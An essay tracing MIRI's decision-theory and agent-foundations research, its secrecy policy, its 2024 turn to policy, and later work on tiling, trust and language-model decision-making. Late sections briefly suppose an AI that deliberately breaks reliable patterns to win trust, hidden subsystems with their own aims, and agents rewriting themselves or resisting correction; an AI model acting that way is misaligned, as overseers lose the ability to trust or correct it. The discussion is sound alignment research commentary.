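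A reader commenting on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post that linked to the update, thought MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimization". He pointed out that in machine learning the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, while MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He doubted that the two meanings had much in common. As an example, he quoted Soares's remark that training a system to optimize for something need not produce one that internally optimizes for it.

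The evolution example supports Soares's claim that search can produce a mind with the wrong goals, but it doesn't show that vague concepts make aiming impossible. People have bred gentle dogs without a theory of gentleness, because they could see how each litter turned out and try again. As in the 2014 agenda, the case for having the theory first depends on people having few tries.

### The rocket analogy

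Yudkowsky made a similar case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 dialogue set in a world where people want to land on the Moon but have no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. A mathematician is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball from an airless planet so that it keeps circling the planet. Nobody plans to send a cannonball to the Moon, but people who can't answer this question don't understand what keeps anything in orbit, and they won't learn it by building stronger fuel tanks.

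The story is the clearest explanation of why MIRI spent years on toy problems. An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill plays the same role in MIRI's research as the cannonball does in the story. Real machines won't face that exact problem, but theorists who can't say what such an agent should conclude about the bill it doesn't take are missing something basic.

Readers of the dialogue, however, already know that an exact theory of motion exists and applies to both cannonballs and rockets. MIRI's critics mainly doubt that an equally exact theory of agents exists. The analogy also depends on the target being far away, since archers hit nearby targets long before Newton by watching where their arrows landed and adjusting their aim.

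### Why decision theory?

Soares's general argument would justify work on any confusing concept. In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger explained why MIRI worked on decision theory in particular. He said there was "a cluster of confusing issues" around counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination, and that these pointed to gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. He added that MIRI was not trying to ensure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic".

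Bensinger argued that people might build a machine that reasons well about chances without knowing probability theory, if they used enough trial and error, as evolution did. But they would be "flying blind", unable to say in advance which designs were promising, predict from a design how safe the system would be, or find the root cause of a fault. He thought the same was true of counterfactual reasoning, which he considered central to what people mean by general AI. Using the rocket comparison, he said that designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering gravity, but is "vastly easier" for someone who already understands gravity.

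Bensinger also quoted a more exact reason from Soares. Let f be a function that takes any action open to an AI and returns a number measuring how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. The whole problem of AI can then be described as finding an action for which f is large. No machine can calculate f exactly, so estimating it requires a theory of logical uncertainty. Defining f also requires choosing the right meaning of "if the AI takes that action", which is the job of decision theory.

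In Newcomb's problem, for example, EDT's version of f is higher for taking one box, and CDT's version is higher for taking both. More computing power helps a machine find the best action according to its f, but doesn't give it a different one. That limit is a better reason to study decision theory in particular than the existence of a cluster of confusing issues. It applies most directly to a machine that scores its options explicitly, and a capable machine might not work that way.

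In another online discussion, Bensinger said that the main reason for the work had never been a fear that people would mistakenly think CDT correct and build it into an AI. He was content for an AI to reason well without anyone programming that reasoning in, provided that the system was safe and people could still see the properties that mattered for alignment. MIRI therefore had no plan to program an AI with FDT. FDT is also not a single algorithm, since the name covers several theories. According to a participant in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares called it a decision theory because they were writing for mainstream philosophers.

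"Never" is too strong, because Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that a machine that reasoned causally might behave badly even if it were otherwise aligned. But Bensinger's account fits what MIRI was saying by 2018. The blackmail cases had been examples in 2014 of what might happen to a machine, while Bensinger treated the strange behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend in those cases as a sign that people misunderstand decision-making, whether or not anybody builds a machine that uses either theory.

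Another participant doubted that this would work. He thought that learning which choices are rational would reveal little about how decision-making works, just as proving hedonistic utilitarianism true would teach nobody any cognitive science. His objection is fair when applied to the dispute about whether taking one box is rational. It is weaker when applied to the question of what a program should conclude when it supposes that it acts differently, because a designer might need that answer whatever she thinks about rationality.

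### Research behind closed doors

In the same update, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Alongside agent foundations, MIRI had begun new work that used software to test its researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find a replacement for the foundations of gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. Soares described the new work as the same sort of problem from a new angle, and said that anyone unexcited by logical induction or FDT probably wouldn't like it either.

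Soares gave several reasons for the secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. He said Faraday hadn't needed to press his notebooks on people, because he could wait for somebody to distil them. Soares was also worried that a theory of aligned optimization might help people build more powerful AI, and he used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell in advance whether it would.

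If deconfusion produced something like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1 is given as between about 1.97 and 2.03. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it does no harm. The right course was much less clear if deconfusion produced something like probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

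The researchers had also noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback, help others in the field and persuade donors. MIRI had enough money to try it. MIRI (2018) told donors that it would spend about $3.5 million that year, up from $2.1 million in 2017, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. It was hiring mostly for the new work, and much more slowly for agent foundations.

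Some agent foundations research stayed public, so outsiders could still read about embedded agency, but they could no longer judge MIRI's work as a whole. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris warned that there were many questions he couldn't answer. Soares wrote in his update that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Readers could not check the solution until then.

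Readers of the update disagreed about the policy. One thought it terrible for building a field but sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress. A doctoral student feared he would spend his dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that future researchers learn the subject from published work years before anyone hires them. Someone else cited NASA's practice of having three teams write the same software independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought rival teams might catch each other's errors in AI safety too.

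This last point matters especially for deconfusion, which is hard to check even in public. Soares admitted that, for now, people would have to recognise it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author, but someone who feels less confused may just have got used to a mistake, and other people can find out only by hearing what he now says.

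### Four arguments for the same research

MIRI's supporters gave many reasons for research on highly reliable agent design, which Rice and Manheim sorted into four categories in 2022. These categories cover all the topics in that research, including decision theory.

| Argument | What it claims | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research does some good for safety, whether or not other research does more | Wei Dai |
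| Deconfusion | Becoming less confused about agents will help people align AI, and they have no hope of doing so otherwise | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and Demski |
| Precise specification | The research can produce a theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up | Demski thought this possible, without necessarily claiming to work towards it |
| Prediction | The research can produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI |

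Precise specification and prediction are special cases of deconfusion, since a theory that achieved either would leave people much less confused. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people satisfactorily understand and predict how at least one advanced system will act. Prediction requires a theory that does this for all advanced systems, including those produced by a training process nobody understands.

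Wentworth compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. In principle, physicists could calculate how a gas behaves from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for prediction, though they thought critics such as Dewey seemed to attribute that view to MIRI.

They define every argument except incidental utility as a claim that alignment is impossible without this research. Not all the statements they collected from MIRI's staff go that far. Demski's does, since he wrote in 2018 that AI safety work seemed "fairly hopeless" while people were so radically confused. But Soares said in 2017 only that understanding counterfactuals would make people more likely to be able to build safe systems, and Bensinger's "vastly easier" is a claim about difficulty, not impossibility.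 Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open. That explains how the theory might reach engineers, but it isn't a claim that they would fail without it.

### Dai's more modest case

Wei Dai, who had invented UDT, claimed less for the research than MIRI did. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he gave reasons for it that would hold even if nobody found the right theory. The work might show what sort of thing rationality is, whether people can make real progress in philosophy, and how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail. He also hoped it would help with old puzzles such as free will and put human rationality on firmer foundations.

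He did not expect people to solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Whatever they came up with, they would still need to make sure that any potentially superintelligent AI could find and correct flaws in its own decision-making. Nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and any proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can only keep looking for flaws, and failing to find more doesn't prove that none remain.

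A reader objected that an AI able to repair any flaw in its decision theory would amount to a solution, so Dai was asking for the thing he thought people couldn't find. Dai answered that the indirect route is easier, just as someone who has to factor a very large number should look for a good method of factoring instead of trying to do it by hand. This is why he cared about metaphilosophy. He thought it plausible that people's way of doing philosophy was already good enough to correct itself, but clear that their way of making decisions was not.

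When another reader pointed out that most of his reasons would justify many other kinds of research, Dai agreed that he hadn't compared decision theory with those alternatives. He found it more tractable than, for example, working out whether a physical system has good or bad experiences. A decision theory has to solve many problems at once, so progress is easier to recognize. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against it.

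Rice and Manheim report that Dai also warned several times that this research might do more harm than good by advancing AI capabilities, and that in 2012 he gave this as a reason he had stopped doing it. Soares had the same worry in 2018 but responded by keeping results secret.

### Is there an exact theory to find?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for a set of beliefs he was sceptical of, including that an ideal decision theory exists. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one short equation that applies to everything, whereas fitness is a useful idea that depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings. If rationality is like fitness, theorists may keep clarifying it without ever finding anything like Newton's laws.

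In 2018 Demski held that the research doesn't need realism about rationality. He said he didn't believe in a true rationality, or a true decision theory, "out there in the world", and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting that. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity, but it gives up the main attraction of the rocket analogy, which is the idea that an exact theory existed to be found.

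Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that an inexact theory wouldn't be enough. Rice and Manheim explain his objection by saying that people can build at least two layers on a precise theory but at most one on an imprecise theory. Their example is economics, where people have tried to build from individual preferences to markets, then to whole economies, then to inflation and recessions. Each layer relies on the one below, so errors near the bottom can ruin everything above.

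MIRI's work would also be useful only if several steps succeeded, each depending on the one before. A theory of counterfactuals would have to improve people's understanding of agents, that understanding would have to suggest a way of building or training one, and the method would have to work on a real system. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding, all three would succeed only about a third of the time. Shah expected MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise to support two or more steps.

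Rice and Manheim note that deconfusion needn't end in a precise theory, since being much less confused might be enough. But Shah's objection is stronger if MIRI gives up on precision, and MIRI has to answer Ngo's doubt if it insists on it. Even a precise theory might be of little use, as Dewey had argued from the example of AIXI. Faraday's case helps MIRI somewhat. His half-formed ideas supported at least one layer of practical work, since engineers were running electric telegraphs about twenty years before Maxwell published his equations. Faraday also developed those ideas over thousands of hours of work with magnets and wires, which bears on another of Ngo's objections.

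In 2020, Ngo argued that agent foundations might not be the best way to become less confused. Machine learning safety research also reduces confusion, and cognitive psychology might too. For example, somebody who wants to know what it means for a system to have a goal could prove theorems about agents, or study trained networks or people. Soares had partly anticipated this argument when he said that even great improvements in the robustness of existing systems would leave a general AI built on similar principles too opaque to align. That is a reason to doubt research on robustness, but Ngo's point also applies to research meant to make such systems less opaque.

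### What would count as failure?

One test of progress Soares offered was whether people could write down something they previously couldn't. A few years earlier, nobody could write down a way, even in principle, to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now people could write down logical induction. He cared more about this change than about the algorithm. The test is a good one because outsiders can apply it without sharing MIRI's sense of what is confusing.

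Decision theory had done less well by this test. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers learned to write down UDT and programs like FairBot. But nobody had written down a general account of logical counterfactuals, which Demski still called a serious difficulty in 2019.

The test can show that people have made progress, but not that they should give up. Soares warned that some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been, so a long period without results is compatible with being on the right path. His historical examples don't show when to give up, since the confusion eventually lifted in all of them. MIRI named no date or result that would have persuaded it to stop. It did believe there was a deadline, because the builders of general AI would need the understanding before they finished. By MIRI's own standard, the research would have failed if they finished and there was still nothing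 for them to use.

If the builders nevertheless aligned their machine, they would refute the claim that alignment is impossible without deconfusion. That claim is also broader than the one in the 2014 abstract, in which Soares and Fallenstein called the study of decision theory necessary. In 2018, Soares argued that precise concepts of optimization and aiming were necessary, and treated decision theory as one place to look for them. To get from that argument to the 2014 claim, MIRI would need to show that no other research could supply those concepts. Ngo objected to this step, and neither Soares nor Bensinger argued for it.

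## 2020 to 2026: MIRI turns to policy, and the premises meet trained models

MIRI did not know how much time it had to solve alignment. In its *December 2020 Newsletter*, it reported that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the research directions it announced in 2018, and that it was scaling them back.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares discussed its non-public project, which looked for a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the work was too slow, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive.

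MIRI continued to work on decision theory. Staff explained afterwards that the institute was still pursuing agent foundations, though its research leaders saw no approach promising enough to concentrate on. Two pieces of public work from 2020 take up Emmy's difficulties as an agent inside her own world. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a physical situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the true one. Demski's own highlights included what he called "a large-ish decision theory result", a revised argument that somebody could "Dutch book" CDT by offering an agent bets that it accepts but that together guarantee it a loss.

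### Policy first

The larger change came in January 2024, when MIRI (2024) published a new strategy under its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. The first of its three objectives was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first. Research came third, and part of it was meant to support the other two.

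MIRI gave two reasons for turning to policy. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them think that people might build dangerous AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for general AI was nine years away. The mean, which included one researcher's forecast of 52 years, was 14.6 years. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the US Senate majority leader had opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

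MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority". That May, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that its communications aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

In a footnote to the January strategy, a colleague at MIRI named Lisa disagreed, arguing that research was the institute's real advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use, and suggested drawing on its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for them. MIRI did not adopt her proposal.

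### The researchers leave

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown increasingly doubtful that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group funded through MIRI before deciding to part ways.

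Demski was one of those who left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and would continue much the same research. He also described working under the policy of keeping results secret. There had always been an idea at MIRI that if the researchers found something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew exactly what. He thought secrecy had slowed the research considerably because nobody outside could respond to it. Soares had expected to lose feedback when he announced the policy.

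In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) described its alignment publications as work that donors had funded in the past, and its governance work and a new book as what they had funded more recently. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, was written for the general public, and its online supplement credits MIRI's governance team with helping on a draft treaty.

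### Out of time, or out of hope?

In its announcements, MIRI mostly attributes its turn to policy to a lack of time. It retracts none of its 2014 arguments, and its new policy still relies on one of the main ones. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that builders need justified confidence in a superintelligence, and that this requires understanding why it will behave well. In January 2024 MIRI wanted governments to halt AI progress until humanity's knowledge and "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena" had changed drastically. Anyone who thought people could align a superintelligence without understanding it would have much less reason to ask for such a halt.

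The team left partly because MIRI's leaders doubted its line of research, as well as whether there was time for it. A reader of the June announcement pointed out that a pause is useful because people can use the extra time. If MIRI expected governments to provide that time, it had a reason to keep supporting research on the problems people would then have to solve. Somebody answering for MIRI said that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though this person thought its existence did more good than harm. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

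A footnote to the January strategy goes further, saying that Soares and Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance human minds, for example by running them on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, the theory may be as necessary as ever, but MIRI's researchers were the wrong people to look for it. This is a large change from 2014, when MIRI chose the topics in its agenda because people could make progress on them immediately. The impossibility claim could still be true, but it no longer gives donors a reason to fund decision theory.

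Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them sharing the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail. The reader suspected that MIRI's own concepts might be the obstacle, much as the idea of absolute rest kept physicists looking for decades for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ingredients of special relativity but never took Einstein's last step. The argument is a fair answer to anyone who treats MIRI's record as proof that the problem can't be solved. But like Soares's historical examples, the relativity example ended in success, so it doesn't show how often a field that seems stuck is about to break through.

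Another reader, who tried to help the departing team find a new home, argued that the theory should be ready in case there was later a short period when AI systems could speed up safety research. That would make the deadline less important, because researchers would only have to develop the theory far enough to tell the AI systems what to look for and to judge their answers. The 2014 agenda made a similar argument against delegating a task one doesn't understand.

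### Trust as the new justification

Demski's research since then connects the old work more directly to safety. He looks for conditions under which an agent's properties tile, meaning that the agent has no motive to change them when it can. He says one agent trusts another if it has no preference for modifying the other when given the opportunity. By this definition, an agent that keeps its own decision method trusts its later self.

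Demski and colleagues list four uses for results about trust:

- An AI that trusts its successors has no motive to remove whatever makes them safe.
- A human who is justified in trusting an AI has solved a version of the alignment problem.
- An AI that trusts humans is content to let them correct it or shut it down.
- A decision theory that recommends replacing itself, as CDT does before Newcomb's problem, is in some sense inconsistent.

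This list puts decision theory and alignment under one heading. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had to argue that a bad decision theory would eventually cause harm, whereas Demski can say that asking whether an agent would keep its decision theory has the same form as asking whether people should keep their AI.

The theorems themselves are modest. The simplest concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, and it goes roughly as follows:

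1. Take any policy that includes a step in which the agent rewrites itself.
2. There is another policy that looks exactly the same from outside but includes no rewriting. If the agent would have opened its case with a soldering iron, it now only pretends to, and afterwards it behaves as the rewritten agent would have behaved.
3. Assume that the world responds only to outward behaviour. Then the two policies earn the same.
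4. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The assumption in step 3 is another form of Yudkowsky's earlier requirement that the problem be fair. It excludes worlds in which agents are penalized for how they think, such as the tournament in which other programs react to how a submitted program decides.

Demski and his co-authors don't find this result very satisfying. One enormous calculation settles everything at the start, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another. Realistic agents have to think further when they meet a new situation, and their earlier selves can't foresee what they will conclude.

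They therefore turned to Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses one response at a time and is uncertain about its others. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets doing so, is told that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability r to choosing red on the other turn, then red is worth 5r and green is worth 10 × (1 − r). Red looks better whenever r is above two-thirds, so an agent that is pessimistic about its other choice can end up with only $5.

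An agent in that position would have reason to rewrite itself. To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, the three authors first had to assume that such traps don't arise. They called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then tried narrower ones, such as allowing each rewrite to change only one response. In Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he summarised in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking, and rewriting is no longer a separate kind of action that always works. He called it an incremental improvement.

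In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski wrote that tiling was perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety but still a long way from giving non-obvious advice. He knew of nobody else who had previously worked on it and was still doing so. He had lost interest in agents that act only on proofs, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and got around Löb's theorem with less suspicious methods. He also warned that researchers might fully solve the clearest open problems and still learn little about when humans should trust AI, because those problems assume an agent with fully specified values, and human values aren't fully specified.

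### More puzzling than before

Wei Dai, who had helped create the subject, became more pessimistic about it. In 2023 he argued that UDT had made decision theory more puzzling than ever. The problems he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would, included how to define logical counterfactuals and whether to use them instead of ordinary conditional probabilities. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems, and most were wide open. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy. He suggested that MIRI had been wrong to present FDT to philosophers as an advance, and might have interested more of them by presenting this line of thought as a sign of how deep the puzzle went.

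Another question on Dai's list is how humans should reason about correlations between their own decisions and those of other agents. An agent that can read its own source code can treat such a correlation as a well-defined mathematical problem, even if it can't solve it, but humans have no such code to read. A language model is in much the same position as humans. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted by training, and even with a copy of those numbers, neither the model nor anyone else could currently determine which decision procedure it follows.

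Demski still defends UDT against philosophers such as MacAskill, who think UDT and CDT answer different questions. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he distinguishes three ways of understanding decision theory, as a search for the best advice to somebody already in a situation, for the best decision procedure to build, or for the best account of the agents that actually exist. He thinks people who take the advice view define decision problems too loosely. In his view, a decision problem should let one insert a decision procedure and calculate what happens.

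The smoking lesion does badly by this standard. An agent that knows it follows CDT also knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so it can't treat its own smoking as evidence of the lesion. Demski concludes that one can't consistently put such an agent into the problem. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, by contrast, one can calculate the result for any agent, and those that leave the extra money behind do better on average.

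But Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback. It judges a policy by the probabilities the agent had before it saw anything, and the designer has to supply these because a decision problem, as he defines it, doesn't include them. CDT and EDT don't need them, since they work from what the agent believes now. The drawback is small for an ideal reasoner like AIXI, which has its starting probabilities built in. It seems large to him when a human and an AI have different concepts, which is the case he most wants to understand.

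### What a language model does when it decides

Soares and Fallenstein thought that engineers might build CDT into a machine without thinking about it, because it was the standard theory. Companies instead train today's language models to predict text, then adjust them according to how well they answer. Nobody writes down a rule for constructing counterfactuals, so researchers have to find out by experiment how such a model treats Newcomb-like problems.

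Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues made the first large attempt to test how language models reason about decision theory in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, published in November 2024. They wrote two kinds of questions in ordinary language. Capability questions, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, have answers that decision theorists agree on. Attitude questions are those on which the theories disagree. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. Attitudes varied considerably between models, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favor EDT more.

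MIRI's 2014 warnings were mostly about CDT, but if models acted on these answers, its arguments against EDT might matter more. An agent that follows EDT cooperates with a copy of itself, so it avoids the mistake that the companion paper uses as its main example. But it also pays $100 million when the researcher's message about the scandal arrives.

But a model's answers are weak evidence of how it would act. If a model says it would take one box, its training text probably included the arguments for doing so, and nothing happens to it if it is wrong. It might behave differently while negotiating for a company with a rival's software. The dataset's tests also cover only models from 2024 or earlier, and a company can change a model's attitudes by training it further. The lean towards EDT among the more capable models might continue in their successors, or it might reflect that generation's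 training.

Games between copies, MIRI's oldest example, also look different with trained models. The companion paper's two programs were deterministic and had to make the same move. Companies usually run language models with some randomness, so two copies with the same instructions can answer differently. Suppose a model cooperates with probability q, and two copies play the companion paper's game, drawing their answers separately. Each earns on average:

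2 × q² + 3 × q × (1 − q) + 1 × (1 − q)² = 1 + q

A model that always cooperates therefore earns 2 against its copy, and one that always defects earns 1. But one copy's draw has no effect on the other's answer, and defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating for every value of q. So CDT and its rivals still disagree when answers are random, but now about whether to evaluate a single answer or the tendency that both copies share.

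How people train a model determines which of these it ends up serving. If trainers let copies of each candidate model play each other and keep the model whose copies earn the most, they select for a high q. If they reward each answer by what it earned against a separately drawn opponent, they reinforce defection, since defecting earned 1 more on average at every q. Trainers using either method could truthfully say, without mentioning decision theory, that they trained a model to earn as much as possible in the same game, but the two methods would produce opposite results.

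This is a better practical reason to know some decision theory than the example of a blackmailer with old source code. A trainer who understands the dispute can check which of the two things her method does. She doesn't need a finished theory of logical counterfactuals for that, because in this game she knows that both players are copies of one network and can calculate the rest. She would need such a theory, which doesn't exist yet, if the other player were a different company's model that resembled hers to an unknown degree.

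### Theory for programs, practice with networks

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* doubted that the tiling problem was the right place to start. He distinguished AI that rewrites itself completely from AI whose learning method stays fixed, and counted deep learning among the systems whose inner workings nobody knows. If the learning method stays fixed, he suggested, it might be easier to show that whatever it produces will probably have some desirable property. Researchers could then set aside the difficulties of full self-modification, which people had already spent years on.

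Demski answered that not knowing the algorithm makes things worse, because people who don't know what is going on inside a trained system can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. He and Garrabrant called this danger subsystem alignment in 2018. He said people also couldn't rely on where training would eventually lead, because an interesting system would take too long to get there. If he is right, a fixed learning method doesn't remove the tiling problem, because the same problem may appear inside the network, where it is harder to see.

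His answer is a good reason to worry about trained networks, but it doesn't show that theorems about UDT would help with them. Most of those theorems concern an agent whose design somebody has chosen, and Demski's description of the designer's view begins with complete control over the design. David Lewis objected that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational and don't know their own minds, and Demski replied that nobody puts flaws into a design on purpose. But trained networks have flaws that nobody chose, so Lewis's question about how a partly rational agent should decide fits them better than the designer's question does. The third view, in which theorists try to describe the agents they find, fits better still, but Rice and Manheim found that nobody at MIRI was promising that kind of theory.

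Demski's current plans allow for this to some extent. In *Abram Demski*, his mentor page for the research training programme MATS, he argues that experiments alone can't settle whether to trust an intelligent system, because such a system can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately. A safety argument therefore has to state its assumptions and connect them rigorously, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do this when one agent must trust another. One of his proposed projects uses two logical inductors, reasoners whose probabilities behave like market prices. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. Neither inductor needs to be a program with a decision theory written into it.

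Demski hopes that this will eventually produce advice for people who build language models. Meanwhile, he has begun guessing what the advice might be, so that others can try it on existing systems. By January 2026 he had written up some of these ideas and found one person interested in testing them. Dewey had asked MIRI for something like this in 2017, when he said that early results ought to help with the AI of the day.

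Theory and experiment also show some sign of approaching each other outside MIRI. One research group found in experiments that trained systems seemed to be moving towards predicting their own actions. It then developed a mathematical theory of agents that do so, which are in almost exactly Emmy's situation. One member of the group named Demski and Garrabrant's work among the inspirations, along with research from the 1990s on learning in games. The group has yet to show whether its mathematics will help anyone predict what a particular trained network does, the same question Dewey asked about AIXI.
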